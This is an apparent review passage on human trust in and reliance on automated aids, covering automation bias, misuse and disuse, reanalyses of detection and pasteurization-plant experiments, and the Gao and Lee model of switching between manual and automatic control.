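An aid's answer can also influence people before they have compared anything. Mosier and Skitka coined the term automation bias for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the extreme case, people adopt the answer at once, while in milder cases they still think about the problem but give the aid's answer too much weight. Layton, Smith and McCoy found that many pilots who had received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives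 than pilots who had received no plan. Automation bias is different from the similarly named bias toward automation, which is an expectation about how well machines perform. Dzindolet and colleagues think that a human adviser's answer could serve as the same kind of shortcut.

Dzindolet and colleagues begin with a fatal accident. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia. They entered part of the code for a radio beacon near Cali, and the flight computer returned a list of matches with a beacon at Bogotá first. The crew selected the first item, as they were used to doing. The computer began turning the aircraft towards Bogotá, which was behind it, and the aircraft hit a mountain shortly afterwards. There is no sign that the crew compared the computer's ability to choose a beacon with their own.

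Experiments by Skitka and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) explains that they looked for two kinds of error in a flight task. An error of commission meant following a wrong prompt from the computer even though foolproof instruments contradicted it. An error of omission meant missing an event because the computer had not reported it, even though the gauges showed it. Skitka and colleagues compared participants who had the aid with others who faced the same events on the gauges without it, and concluded that the aid had made people less vigilant.

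Dzindolet and colleagues looked for automation bias in the soldier task by letting students see the detector's output before they answered. About half of the slides contained a soldier. After each slide, students saw the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. They then had as long as they liked to decide and to rate their confidence. Both kinds of error counted as equally serious. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

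The two rates do not support that conclusion, because someone who used the detector perfectly would also err more often when it was wrong. How much more can be calculated. Suppose a student alone would be right on 80% of the slides. On each slide they form an impression *x*, a number that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around *d*/2 when a soldier is present and around −*d*/2 when not. A *d* of 1.68 yields the 80%. By Bayes' rule, the impression changes the logarithm of the odds that a soldier is present by *dx*. A detector that is right with probability *a* adds *L* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) to this if its verdict is "present" and subtracts *L* if its verdict is "absent". The ideal student answers "present" when the total is above zero. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, this student's error rates are

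Φ(−*d*/2 − *L*/*d*) when the detector is right, and

Φ(−*d*/2 + *L*/*d*) when it is wrong.

The second rate is always higher for a detector that is better than chance. The results for the experiment's three detectors are as follows.

| Detector is right | Ideal student's errors when it is right | Ideal student's errors when it is wrong | Ideal student's errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 14% | 27% | 19% |
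| 75% of the time | 7% | 43% | 16% |
| 90% of the time | 2% | 68% | 8% |

The real students' error rates of 13% and 27% are almost exactly those of an ideal user of the weakest detector. An ideal user of the better detectors would have erred far more often on the slides that the detector got wrong, but would have more than made up for it on the slides it got right. By this benchmark, the students relied on the 75% and 90% detectors too little. The framework's own standard leads to the same conclusion for the best detector. A student with the observed rates would make errors on 14% of all slides (0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 27%), whereas the detector alone would make errors on 10%. The students' error was therefore disuse, since they would have done better by following the detector blindly.

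This reanalysis uses rates of 0.27 and 0.13, which are averages over the three groups, and students with the best detector may have had different ones. Dzindolet and colleagues also derived the rates from confidence ratings, as one minus the area under a signal-detection curve, so they are not simple proportions of wrong answers. Allowing for that under the same assumptions makes the students' reliance look even weaker. A more serious limit is that the reanalysis assumes the student and the detector err independently. If both tended to fail on the slides with the best-hidden soldiers, students would err more often when the detector was wrong even if they ignored it, and the two rates would be even poorer evidence of misuse. A group that judged the same slides without a detector would show how much of the difference between the rates was due to hard slides.

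McCarley used this more demanding kind of comparison in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* because users tend to disregard the advice of imperfect aids even when it would help them. Participants performed a detection task with and without an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. McCarley compared their results with models of how a person might combine their own judgment with the aid's, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient.

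This criticism does not undermine the evidence for automation bias from the flight experiments, because they do not depend on the same measure. An ideal user would never follow a prompt that foolproof instruments contradict. However, the soldier experiments are no longer evidence that early verdicts turn disuse into misuse. Students may have relied too little on a good detector in both arrangements, with the underreliance less obvious when they could use its verdict as advice.

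### Effort, and what rewards should do

Perceived utility affects use a second time through the effort that people are willing to make. Someone who works with a more capable partner may feel that their own contribution hardly matters and leave the work to the partner, which psychologists call social loafing or free riding. Dzindolet and colleagues explain it with Shepperd's expectancy-value theory, in which motivation depends on three things:

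- Expectancy is how far a person believes that their effort is necessary for the group to succeed. High perceived utility lowers it, because a person with an excellent aid feels dispensable.
- Instrumentality is how far they believe that the group's success will bring them a good outcome.
- Outcome value is how much the outcome matters to them, less the cost of working for it.

When any of these is low, people make less effort and rely on the aid more.

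The evidence for the first two comes from groups of people. Harkins and Petty asked participants to think of uses for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. Group members produced fewer ideas than people working alone when the object was a knife, an easy case, but not when it was a detached doorknob, presumably because each felt that a hard task needed their contribution. Shepperd varied the chance of a reward for good work. Participants with a one in 200 chance performed worse than those with a seven in ten chance, although they greatly overestimated their odds. Neither experiment involved a machine, and a gunner may have reasons to make an effort that do not apply to listing uses for a knife.

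Dzindolet and colleagues list four factors related to effort: the number of other tasks, fatigue, boredom, and the trouble of switching between the aid and manual work, which they call cognitive overhead. Overhead favours whichever mode is already in use, so it leads to misuse if the person began with the aid and to disuse if they began by hand. It can hardly explain why Lee and Moray's operators so rarely changed mode, since changing was easy in their plant. The number of tasks has better support. In the monitoring studies, people relied too much on the automation when they also had two tasks to do by hand, but not when they only had to monitor. This agrees with the theory, although people with three tasks may miss faults because they are looking elsewhere, not because they have decided to save effort.

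Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, found less support for the framework among 253 students who searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Their trust in an automated system affected whether they used it. Their wish to reduce mental load did not, which counts against the effort route. Their belief in their own ability also had no effect, either alone or in combination with trust, which counts against the comparison at the centre of the framework. A single laboratory task cannot refute either idea, particularly if the students differed little in how able they felt, but this is one of the few studies to have measured all three factors together.

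Rewards and penalties make the outcome more important. According to the effort route, people will then work harder, do the task themselves and use the aid less. Dzindolet and colleagues accept this consequence for combat, where they expect disuse to be a greater problem than misuse, which they think might not occur at all. They mention Gulf War soldiers who turned off their automated systems. This behavior fits the prediction, but it would fit equally well if the soldiers distrusted those systems. Yet when they discuss the coupon experiments, they predict that larger rewards or penalties would have decreased disuse.

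These predictions conflict if they concern the same kind of choice. In the earlier example, the student was right 80% of the time and the detector 90%, and refusing the detector cost the student only 50 cents on average. At 50 dollars an answer, a student who cares about money should accept the detector. By the effort route, however, the higher stake should make the same student try harder and keep the task. Unless that raises their accuracy by ten percentage points, the extra motivation increases their loss.

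The coupon experiments avoid this difficulty because Dzindolet and colleagues designed them so that choosing oneself took as much effort as choosing the detector. A large reward could therefore reduce disuse in a way that doesn't involve effort, for example by making students think harder about the error counts or by making them less willing to sacrifice reward for the feeling of control. But the framework doesn't link the importance of an outcome to the accuracy of the comparison or to the weight that people give to control. It needs such a link to explain the predicted effect of rewards on the coupon choice. With such a link, the net effect of high stakes would depend on whether people respond by working harder at the task or by thinking harder about who should do it.

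### When people knowingly choose the worse option

The refusals in the coupon studies had different causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguished three ways a person can make the wrong choice.

A recognition error occurs when a person does not realise that they have both an automated and a manual option. An appraisal error occurs when they know of both but misjudge the value of either, for example when the biases in the 2001 framework make the less reliable option seem more reliable. An action error occurs when they knowingly choose the option with the lower expected outcome. Relative trust, in its usual form, explains only appraisal errors, because it assumes that people know they have a choice and act on their comparison.

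Feedback and training in judging one's own accuracy should reduce appraisal errors. A person who has not noticed an option needs a display or procedure that draws attention to it, and better estimates will not help. Action errors are the hardest to correct with information, because the person already has it. The 81% who preferred their own decisions after learning that the detector was far better seem to have made action errors, provided that they believed the figures and wanted only the coupons. Some may have expected to do better on the ten slides that counted than they had done before, which would make theirs an appraisal error.

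Researchers can make this escape harder by giving people an aid that never errs. In *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis supervised by Beck, Cornelius (2015) did so in a simulation of soldiers' decisions whether to fire. Cornelius uses the term "intent error" for knowingly choosing the option with the lower probability of success. Some participants worked alone, and others could rely on the aid's advice. Correct decisions earned 0, 3 or 6 credit points, depending on the group.

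Participants with the machine made fewer errors, so most of its benefit did not require anyone to overcome a preference for self-reliance. They also answered faster than unaided participants when they were correct, but more slowly when they were wrong. Cornelius interprets the fast answers as System 1 thinking, which is quick and automatic, as opposed to System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. The slow errors suggest that people who went against the machine had hesitated first. They may have deliberated and decided to trust their own eyes, or been torn between two answers without carefully judging whether they or the machine was more reliable. Response times alone are not enough to tell which.

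The credit points made no significant difference in any of the analyses, although Cornelius had expected them to. This supports neither of the framework's two predictions about rewards. Six points may have been too few to matter to the participants. The effects could also have cancelled out if some participants responded to a higher reward by working harder and others by following the machine more closely.

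## How people judge the aid and themselves

People who compare an aid with themselves have to estimate how reliable each is, usually without knowing either. Most of what they learn about the aid comes from the errors they see it make. They may learn even less about themselves, because they often don't notice their own mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues hold that people start out expecting too much of machines and overrating their own performance. How the two estimates change later depends on which errors people notice and who or what they blame for the results.

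### Which faults operators notice

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on what makes operators distrust a machine, using a simulated pasteurization plant. The plant's pump could have a control fault, which made it deliver a different flow from the one the operator had requested, or a display fault, which made the screen show the wrong flow. Either fault could be constant or vary at random. Jieun Lee, whose thesis repeats the work, reports that the sample was six male engineering students.

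These operators based their trust mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. That isn't unreasonable, since a harmless fault may later become harmful. Distrust of one function of the pump also spread to its other function, but not to a separate automatic component or to other plants.

Lee rebuilt the plant and had twelve male students in Japan operate it. The analysis included the nine who kept it from crashing. Under the constant control fault, the pump delivered 10% more than the operator asked for. Under the variable fault, it added a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. An operator who asked for 20 litres a second would get 22 under the constant fault and usually between 19.2 and 20.8 under the variable one. The constant fault is larger, but an operator who recognises it can cancel it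 by asking for 18.2 litres a second.

Operators turned 91% of the milk into product when the control fault was constant and 95% when it varied, yet control faults made no significant difference to overall trust. A randomly varying display lowered overall trust from 83 to 75 on a scale of 100. In a second sample of engineering students, ten of whom were included in the analysis, a varying display also reduced trust in the pump's control from 81 to 69, although the display had no direct effect on the flow.

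This looks like the spread of distrust that Muir and Moray described, but operators may have been unable to locate the fault. They see the pump only through its display, so when the number on the screen drifts from the number they typed in, either the pump or the display could be wrong. Nine of the twelve students in the first sample noticed errors but could not say how control and display errors differed. Muir and Moray's operators could apparently tell them apart, so this explanation fits the newer data better than the original data.

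People may also judge the pump on different evidence depending on whether they or the automatic controller is running it. In the first sample, three operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic mode. Among the manual operators, overall trust was most closely related to ratings of competence, such as whether the pump produced the requested flow. Among the automatic-mode operators, it was most closely related to what the questionnaire called responsibility, which included whether the pump kept up the volume of milk in the system. Three people per group is far too few to establish a difference, but one would make sense, because someone who types in flow rates can check each one, while someone who leaves the controller on sees mainly the overall result.

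### Whether trust begins as faith

Muir and Moray asked operators at several points to rate their overall trust in a pump and, separately, its predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. In their regressions, faith best predicted overall trust early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir had expected faith to come last. The finding that trust begins as faith is about differences between operators. Early in the experiment, those who reported more faith in the pump also reported more trust, but the study did not observe individual operators passing through three stages.

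The replications did not reproduce this order. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 attempt by Lee and others as failed. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments, the second with engineering students to match the original sample. In both, dependability was the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. In the thesis's first sample, dependability alone accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in trust at all four measurements. In its second sample, dependability was the best predictor at three measurements, and faith was the best at the end of training.

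The same researchers did much of the work, and the thesis draws partly on the results that Long and colleagues published, so these are not independent confirmations. The circumstances had also changed since Muir's experiments. Muir and Moray paid a bonus, and their operators left the pump on automatic about 12% of the time, compared with 64% and 27% in Lee's two samples. Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation, and also mentions cultural differences and uncertainty about the original plant's settings.

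Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. Operators rated dependability by how far they could "count on the pump to do its job" and overall trust by how far they trusted the pump, which is almost the same question. Faith meant expecting the pump to cope with other states of the system in the future, which someone could doubt while trusting the pump today. If the wording explains the result, dependability should predict trust best at any stage, and a translation into Japanese could easily change which two questions sound most alike. The regressions are fragile in any case, because nine operators with one rating each give an analysis little power to separate three correlated qualities, and six give it even less.

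So neither order has solid support. These ratings also can't show what trust is based on before people have any evidence, because operators had already used the pump when they gave the first ones. This is less of a problem for the comparison with self-confidence, which uses only the overall level of trust. But the order would affect how easily that level changes. A person who trusts out of faith has seen little of the aid's work and should revise their opinion quickly once they see more.

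### How quickly trust falls and returns

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants use an aid to identify and manage faults in a supervised system. The aid's failures changed both participants' trust and their tendency to accept its advice unchecked more than its correct recommendations did. Failures also had more effect than successes in Lee and Moray's plant.

This imbalance can be enough to make people reject a good aid. If, to use invented values, each failure lowers trust by 1 point and each success raises it by 0.1, the aid needs ten successes for every failure to keep trust steady, so it must be right about 91% of the time. An aid that is right 85% of the time will steadily lose trust, even if its user would be right only 70% of the time. People whose trust changes in this way judge the aid against a fixed standard, regardless of their own reliability.

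Recovery may also be incomplete. In *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002), eight drivers in a simulator followed a car that braked hard once in each of 15 trials, and an alarm warned them of a possible collision. In trials 7 to 9 the system also gave false alarms. The drivers' trust fell, and they took longer to brake after a warning. Neither measure returned to its earlier level over the last six trials, although the system worked perfectly again. Jieun Lee cites studies of automated driving in which trust did recover fully after a failure. Six trials of about three minutes each may have been too short for a full recovery.

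Nine other drivers experienced missing alarms instead of false ones, and their trust fell further. But the Georgia Tech thesis mentioned earlier found that false alarms harmed trust more than misses did. The loss of trust probably depends more on an error's consequences than on its type. A driver who gets no warning while the car ahead brakes hard is frightened and can hardly overlook the failure. Someone watching a screen full of symbols may not notice a missed target but will notice a false alarm.

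Abe and colleagues also found that drivers braked later when an installed warning system stayed silent than when the car had no warning system. Practice may account for part of the difference, since the drives without the system came last. But the result also fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Trust therefore affects how much people learn about an aid's reliability. A driver who relies on the alarm watches the road less, and so notices fewer of its errors, and notices them later, than a suspicious driver who keeps checking.

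Most of these experiments start with a good aid that then fails, but aids that learn from data may improve with use. An online experiment tested both kinds of change with 98 people, most of them recruited at Dalhousie University in Canada. They judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The true ratio was 51 to 49, and they saw the image for 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its recommendation beforehand. Over 300 trials, its reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of ten points every 50 trials. The participants knew that its accuracy might vary, but nobody told them whether the aid's answers or their own were right. They rated their trust and their self-confidence after every ten trials.

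Trust fell in both groups. It fell after a delay among people whose aid got worse, as one would expect, but it also fell steadily among people whose aid improved. Their trust did not rise even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no errors. Yet their accuracy improved along with the aid's, so they must have followed it at least some of the time, even as they reported trusting it less and less.

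In a second experiment, 49 new participants used an aid that was right 70% of the time at first and reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 trials. Their trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. While the aid was right 80% or 90% of the time, trust rose among people whose aid had started at 70% but fell among those whose aid had started at 50%. Trust therefore cannot have depended only on the aid's present performance.

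Lee and Moray's transfer function allows for such effects of history because it carries part of past trust forward, but it also predicts that trust will eventually recover when an aid stops failing. One interpretation is that a bad start makes people give up on an aid. Earlier research had suggested that aids need to be right about 70% of the time to be useful at all, but the ratings do not quite support treating 70% as the level at which trust begins to grow. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the other group trusted an aid that was no more accurate than a coin toss. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so people were not randomly assigned to the aids.

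### Using one's own answer to mark the aid's

With no feedback, the participants could judge the aid only by comparing its recommendations with what they saw for themselves. People probably do this often outside the laboratory too. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, but sees at once whether a computer's suggestion matches their own opinion.

As a result, an aid's mistakes on easy cases stand out. Two experiments on target detection tested how people react to such mistakes. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. The second also varied whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

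When an aid fails on a case that any person would get right, that is a good reason to distrust it on easy cases, but it may be weak evidence about how it does on hard ones. It seems natural to expect the aid to do even worse on hard cases, because people who can't do easy sums can't do hard ones either, but a machine may have quite different difficulties. Suppose that half of all cases are easy. A person is right on 98% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, or 79% overall. The aid is right on 90% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones, or 87.5% overall. The person will notice nearly all of the aid's errors on easy cases and few of its errors on hard cases. If this leads them to ignore the aid altogether, they stay at 79%. If they follow it only on the hard cases, they reach 91.5%, which is better than either alone.

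Agreement is also a poor measure when the person is not much good at the task. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *h* and the aid with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

*A* = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) = ½ + ½(2*a* − 1)(2*h* − 1)

The table gives the result for three people of different ability.

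| Aid is right | Agrees with a person who is right 55% of the time | Agrees with a person who is right 80% of the time | Agrees with a person who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 52% | 62% | 68% |
| 90% of the time | 54% | 74% | 86% |
| 100% of the time | 55% | 80% | 95% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time can barely tell a perfect aid from a coin toss, while someone who is right 95% of the time can easily tell them apart. This may explain why, in the experiments with the coloured squares, people's trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when their self-confidence was higher. The explanation assumes that they felt surer because they saw the colours better, which would also have helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. However, confidence and skill often diverge. The formula also assumes that people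 form their own opinion independently, whereas these participants saw the recommendation before the image.

The formula does not explain why trust fell as the aid improved, since agreement should have risen slightly. Perhaps people started with high expectations and slowly lowered them because they seemed to disagree with the aid half the time.

### What people learn about themselves

Self-confidence should depend on how well a person does the task without the aid, but people who use an aid get little evidence of this. The three operators in Lee's first sample who never left automatic mode had practised manual control in training, but the experiment taught them nothing more about how well they would have done by hand. Similarly, the three who always used manual control learned nothing more about the controller. Lee also cites work by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which operators' self-confidence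 grew while they worked in manual mode. People may therefore become surer of themselves by doing the task, whether or not they were better at it than the aid to begin with.

When a person and a machine work together, it can be hard to tell which deserves credit for the result. In Lee's plant, the operator always controlled the heater by hand, even with the pump on automatic, so the plant's score depended on the operator's skill as well as on the pump. Yet operators with higher scores also rated the pump as more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.18 in the first sample and 0.36 in the second. This is partly justified, because a bad pump does reduce the score, but operators may also have given the pump credit for their own skill.

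In the second sample, Lee also asked about self-confidence. After first using the automatic mode, nine of the twelve students said they had no confidence that they understood the pump system completely. Trust and self-confidence were then correlated, at 0.63 during training and 0.59 in the experiment. Faults in the pump had no significant effect on self-confidence. The correlation may mean that people credit both themselves and the machine when things go well, but it would also appear if some students gave high ratings to everything.

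The difference between trust and self-confidence varies less when the two ratings rise and fall together. If the ratings vary equally and are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of either rating. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.9 times.

People who blame themselves for an aid's mistakes can come to trust themselves too little relative to the aid. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong and colleagues (2022) tracked how people's confidence in an AI system and in themselves changed as they had good and bad experiences with its suggestions. People's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted a suggestion. People also often blamed themselves for the AI's failures, which led to what Chong and colleagues call a vicious cycle of relying on an AI that performs poorly.

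Comparing trust with self-confidence can produce this cycle if people blame themselves more than the aid. Suppose that someone rates both their trust and their self-confidence at 7, then accepts a suggestion that turns out badly. If their trust falls to 6 but their self-confidence falls to 5, the difference between the two rises from 0 to +1, and they are more likely to accept the next suggestion than they were before the failure. Each further failure that they blame mainly on themselves makes them rely on the aid more. If reliance depended on trust alone, they would rely on the aid less after each failure, because their trust has fallen.

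*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on advice from an AI system. The study gave 249 people logical reasoning problems to examine the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their performance. If the participants who overestimated themselves were also the less competent ones, the people who would gain most from an aid are the least inclined to use it. A tutorial helped those who overestimated themselves judge their performance more accurately, but it could make reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves.

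The two findings are compatible, because a person may overrate their ability at first and later take too much of the blame for a particular failure. Which error prevails depends on whether they learn that the result was bad. If they don't, they can't blame anyone for the failure, and their initial overconfidence can last indefinitely.

### How a small error in each estimate reverses the comparison

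In the example at the beginning, the person was right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, but the person wrongly kept the task because they had separately overestimated their own accuracy and underestimated the aid's. When people judge an aid by how often it agrees with them, overestimating their own accuracy causes them to underestimate the aid's.

By the formula above, this person and this aid agree on 74% of cases. The person can observe this rate, but to work out the aid's reliability from it, they also need to know their own. If they misjudge their own reliability, they will also get the aid's wrong.

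| Reliability the person believes they have | Reliability they then infer for the aid | Who seems better |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98% | The aid |
| 80% (correct) | 90% (correct) | The aid |
| 85% | 84% | The person |
| 90% | 80% | The person |
| 100% | 74% | The person |

A person who overrates their own accuracy by only five points blames the aid for disagreements caused by their own errors, underestimates its reliability by six points, and concludes that they are slightly better than an aid that makes half as many errors as they do. More experience doesn't correct this, because in another thousand cases they would only see again that they and the aid agree 74% of the time.

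Chance adds further error when people have little experience with the aid. Over 50 cases, someone who correctly estimates their own accuracy at 80% will agree with this aid 37 times on average. About 13% of the time, they will agree fewer than 34 times by chance and infer that the aid is less reliable than they are. Longer experience removes this error but not the one in the table.

An expert who is too modest runs the same risk. Someone who is right 90% of the time and has an aid that is right 80% of the time will also agree with it on 74% of cases, because swapping the two accuracies doesn't change the formula's result. If the expert believes they are right only 84% of the time, they will infer that the aid is right 85% of the time and hand over the task. Over 200 decisions, the aid will then make 40 errors where the expert would have made 20.

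## From preference to switching

A person may trust themselves more than an aid and still leave the aid in control. Lee and Moray's model captured this tendency only as an effect of past use. One reason for the tendency is that switching takes effort. If switching is as bad for a person as failing one task, and they expect present conditions to last for ten tasks, taking over is worthwhile only if their chance of success is more than 10 percentage points higher than the aid's. Someone who keeps using a slightly inferior aid may therefore be making a good choice.

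The evidence is also noisy. A few bad results may be chance, and an operator who changed mode whenever the comparison reversed would go back and forth without benefit. People also see little of whichever party is not in control. Lee and See point out that someone can watch a system that cues possible targets without following its cues, but can watch a pump controller only while it runs the pump. An operator who has taken over the pump gets no evidence for giving it back unless they switch the controller on as an experiment and risk worse results for a while.

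### Preference builds up over time

Gao and Lee built their model of switching on decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993 to describe how people deliberate under uncertainty. According to this theory, people's preference shifts as their attention moves among possible events, and they decide once the preference is strong enough.

In Gao and Lee's illustration, a fault may affect either the automation or manual control. An operator who relies on the automation loses 500 points if the automation has the fault and gains 500 if manual control has it. An operator who works by hand gains 200 points in the first case and loses 200 in the second. If 60% of the operator's attention is on a possible automation fault, manual control seems better by 140 points. If that share drops to 40%, automation seems better by 140 points, although nothing in the plant has changed.

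Preference accumulates these momentary comparisons:

*P*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*P*(*n* − 1) + *d* + ε(*n*)

Here *P*(*n*) is the preference for automation after *n* steps, *d* is the average difference in value between automatic and manual control, and ε(*n*) is the random effect of shifting attention. The constant *s* is the fraction of the earlier preference that fades at each step. With this equation, preference levels off at *d*/*s*, which is four times *d* if *s* is 0.25. Gao and Lee replaced *d* with *sd* so that preference levels off at *d*. They thereby assume that an operator's preference will eventually match the true difference between the options.

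The original theory covers single decisions, but an operator makes a series of them, and each affects what the operator sees next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that change with experience. These beliefs shape trust and self-confidence, in line with Ajzen and Fishbein's scheme.

### The model's equations

The operator has one belief about the aid's capability, *B*ₐ, and another about their own capability by hand, *B*ₘ. Both beliefs follow the same rule. If *C* is the true capability and the operator can currently observe it, then

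*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₁)[*C*(*n* − 1) − *B*(*n* − 1)]

If the operator cannot observe it, then

*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₀)[*B*(0) − *B*(*n* − 1)]

The constant *b*₁ describes how well the display conveys capability. When *b*₁ is 1, the operator knows at each step how capable the party was one step earlier, and when it is 10, they correct only a tenth of their error at each step. While they cannot observe a party, their belief drifts back towards their first opinion, *B*(0), at a speed that depends on *b*₀. The belief returns to *B*(0) immediately if *b*₀ is 1 and barely moves if *b*₀ is very large.

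Trust and self-confidence are lagged versions of these beliefs:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*T*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₐ(*n*) + ε(*n*)

*SC*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*SC*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₘ(*n*) + ε(*n*)

Each equation has its own random term. Preference is the difference between trust and self-confidence:

*P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*)

Finally, switching depends on a threshold θ in each direction. An operator who is using the automation takes over when *P* falls below −θ, and an operator who is working by hand returns control to the automation when *P* rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, operators stay in their current mode. Gao and Lee interpret θ as the strength of preference that people require before they decide, which should be greater when the decision is important, complex or risky. Reluctance to make the effort of switching would have the same effect, so an observed threshold is not enough to tell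 whether people are being careful or avoiding effort.

### How a fault leads to a takeover

This example leaves out the noise. An aid is in control, trust starts at 0.8, and self-confidence stays at 0.6. Faults lower the aid's believed capability to 0.3 at step 1. At each step, trust moves a quarter of the way toward believed capability. The threshold is 0.1. After step 4 the aid works normally again, and the operator can see this.

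| Step | Believed capability of the aid | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.20 | Aid |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.68 | +0.08 | Aid |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.58 | −0.02 | Aid |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | Aid |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.46 | −0.14 | Operator |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.54 | −0.06 | Operator |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.61 | +0.01 | Operator |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.66 | +0.06 | Operator |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.69 | +0.09 | Operator |
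| 9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.12 | Aid |

Self-confidence overtakes trust at step 2, but the operator takes over only at step 4. They return control to the automation at step 9, once trust exceeds 0.7. Without a threshold, they would have taken over at step 2 and returned control at step 6. The lag in trust and the threshold both contribute to the delay.

Trust between 0.5 and 0.7 does not determine the mode. The aid is in control when trust has fallen to 0.58, and the operator is in control when trust has risen to 0.61. Someone who knew only the two ratings would predict the wrong mode at both steps. This kind of delayed response, which depends on the direction of the change, is called hysteresis. Lee and See recommend the concept for describing how trust can fail to match an aid's capability.

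Control changes suddenly even though trust changes gradually. If the fault had lasted three steps, the operator would not have taken over, whereas a fault of four steps leads to five steps of manual control. A small difference in the fault's depth can also determine whether the operator takes over. If the aid's believed capability fell only to 0.5, trust would approach 0.5 without dropping below it, and the operator would never take over, even though they considered the aid worse than themselves. If it fell to 0.49, they would take over at step 12.

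The operator in the table could see the aid recover. If they can't observe the aid while it is off, their belief in its capability instead drifts back towards their first opinion. With a first opinion of 0.8 and a *b*₀ of 50, which is about the value Gao and Lee found to fit best, they would keep manual control for more than 80 steps. With a first opinion of 0.7 or lower, they would never return control. The drift doesn't depend on what the aid is doing, so an operator with a high first opinion would eventually return control even to an aid that was still faulty.

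Gao and Lee simulated both kinds of aid and found no difference in use until the aid recovered. After that, operators returned sooner to the aid they could observe. This might explain why trust in a pump controller did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's plant, while people in other studies went back to using automation right away. But this explanation is after the fact, and those studies differed in many other ways.

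Hidden aids can also turn a small initial difference in trust between people into a large one. Lee and See describe two operators with almost equal trust, only one of whom switches the automation on. That operator sees it work and trusts it more, while the other's trust may decline.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data that Katrina See collected in 2002. In her experiment, 24 people ran a simulated juice pasteurization plant for 38 four-minute trials. Some heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. Faults affected automatic control on one day and manual control on another, growing over ten trials each time.

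The model's output was the proportion of operators who spent a given share of each trial in automatic control. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials, and the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions. They fitted some of its constants to the same data, so these percentages show how well the model describes the experiment, not how well it would predict a new one.

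They also changed one constant at a time in the condition with the informative sound in which manual control failed first.

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| As fitted, with *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 | 79% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 4% |
| Trust and self-confidence ignore new evidence (*s* = 0) | 38% |
| Trust and self-confidence follow beliefs at once (*s* = 1) | 77% |
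| No noise | 48% |
| No initial bias towards automation | 77% |

The threshold matters far more than the lag in trust. Operators in the experiment spent nearly all of a trial in one mode or the other. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched back and forth within trials. If the two parties are equally capable and *s* is 0.5, noise alone reverses the sign of the preference at one step in three. With the high threshold, the simulated operators never changed their first decision. Removing the lag in trust and self-confidence worsened the model's results by only two percentage points. But beliefs still lagged behind capability in that version, so this result does not show that operators respond to faults at once.

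The model predicted some of the ratings less accurately. When manual control failed first, its predictions of trust correlated at about 0.9 with operators' average ratings in both the informative-sound and noise conditions. For self-confidence, the correlation was 0.86 with the informative sound but only 0.47 with noise. Gao and Lee attribute the low correlation mostly to one operator, whose self-confidence collapsed as soon as the fault began. One unusual person can easily distort an average over about six people. But people probably do differ in how quickly they lose confidence, and the model uses the same constants for everyone in a condition.

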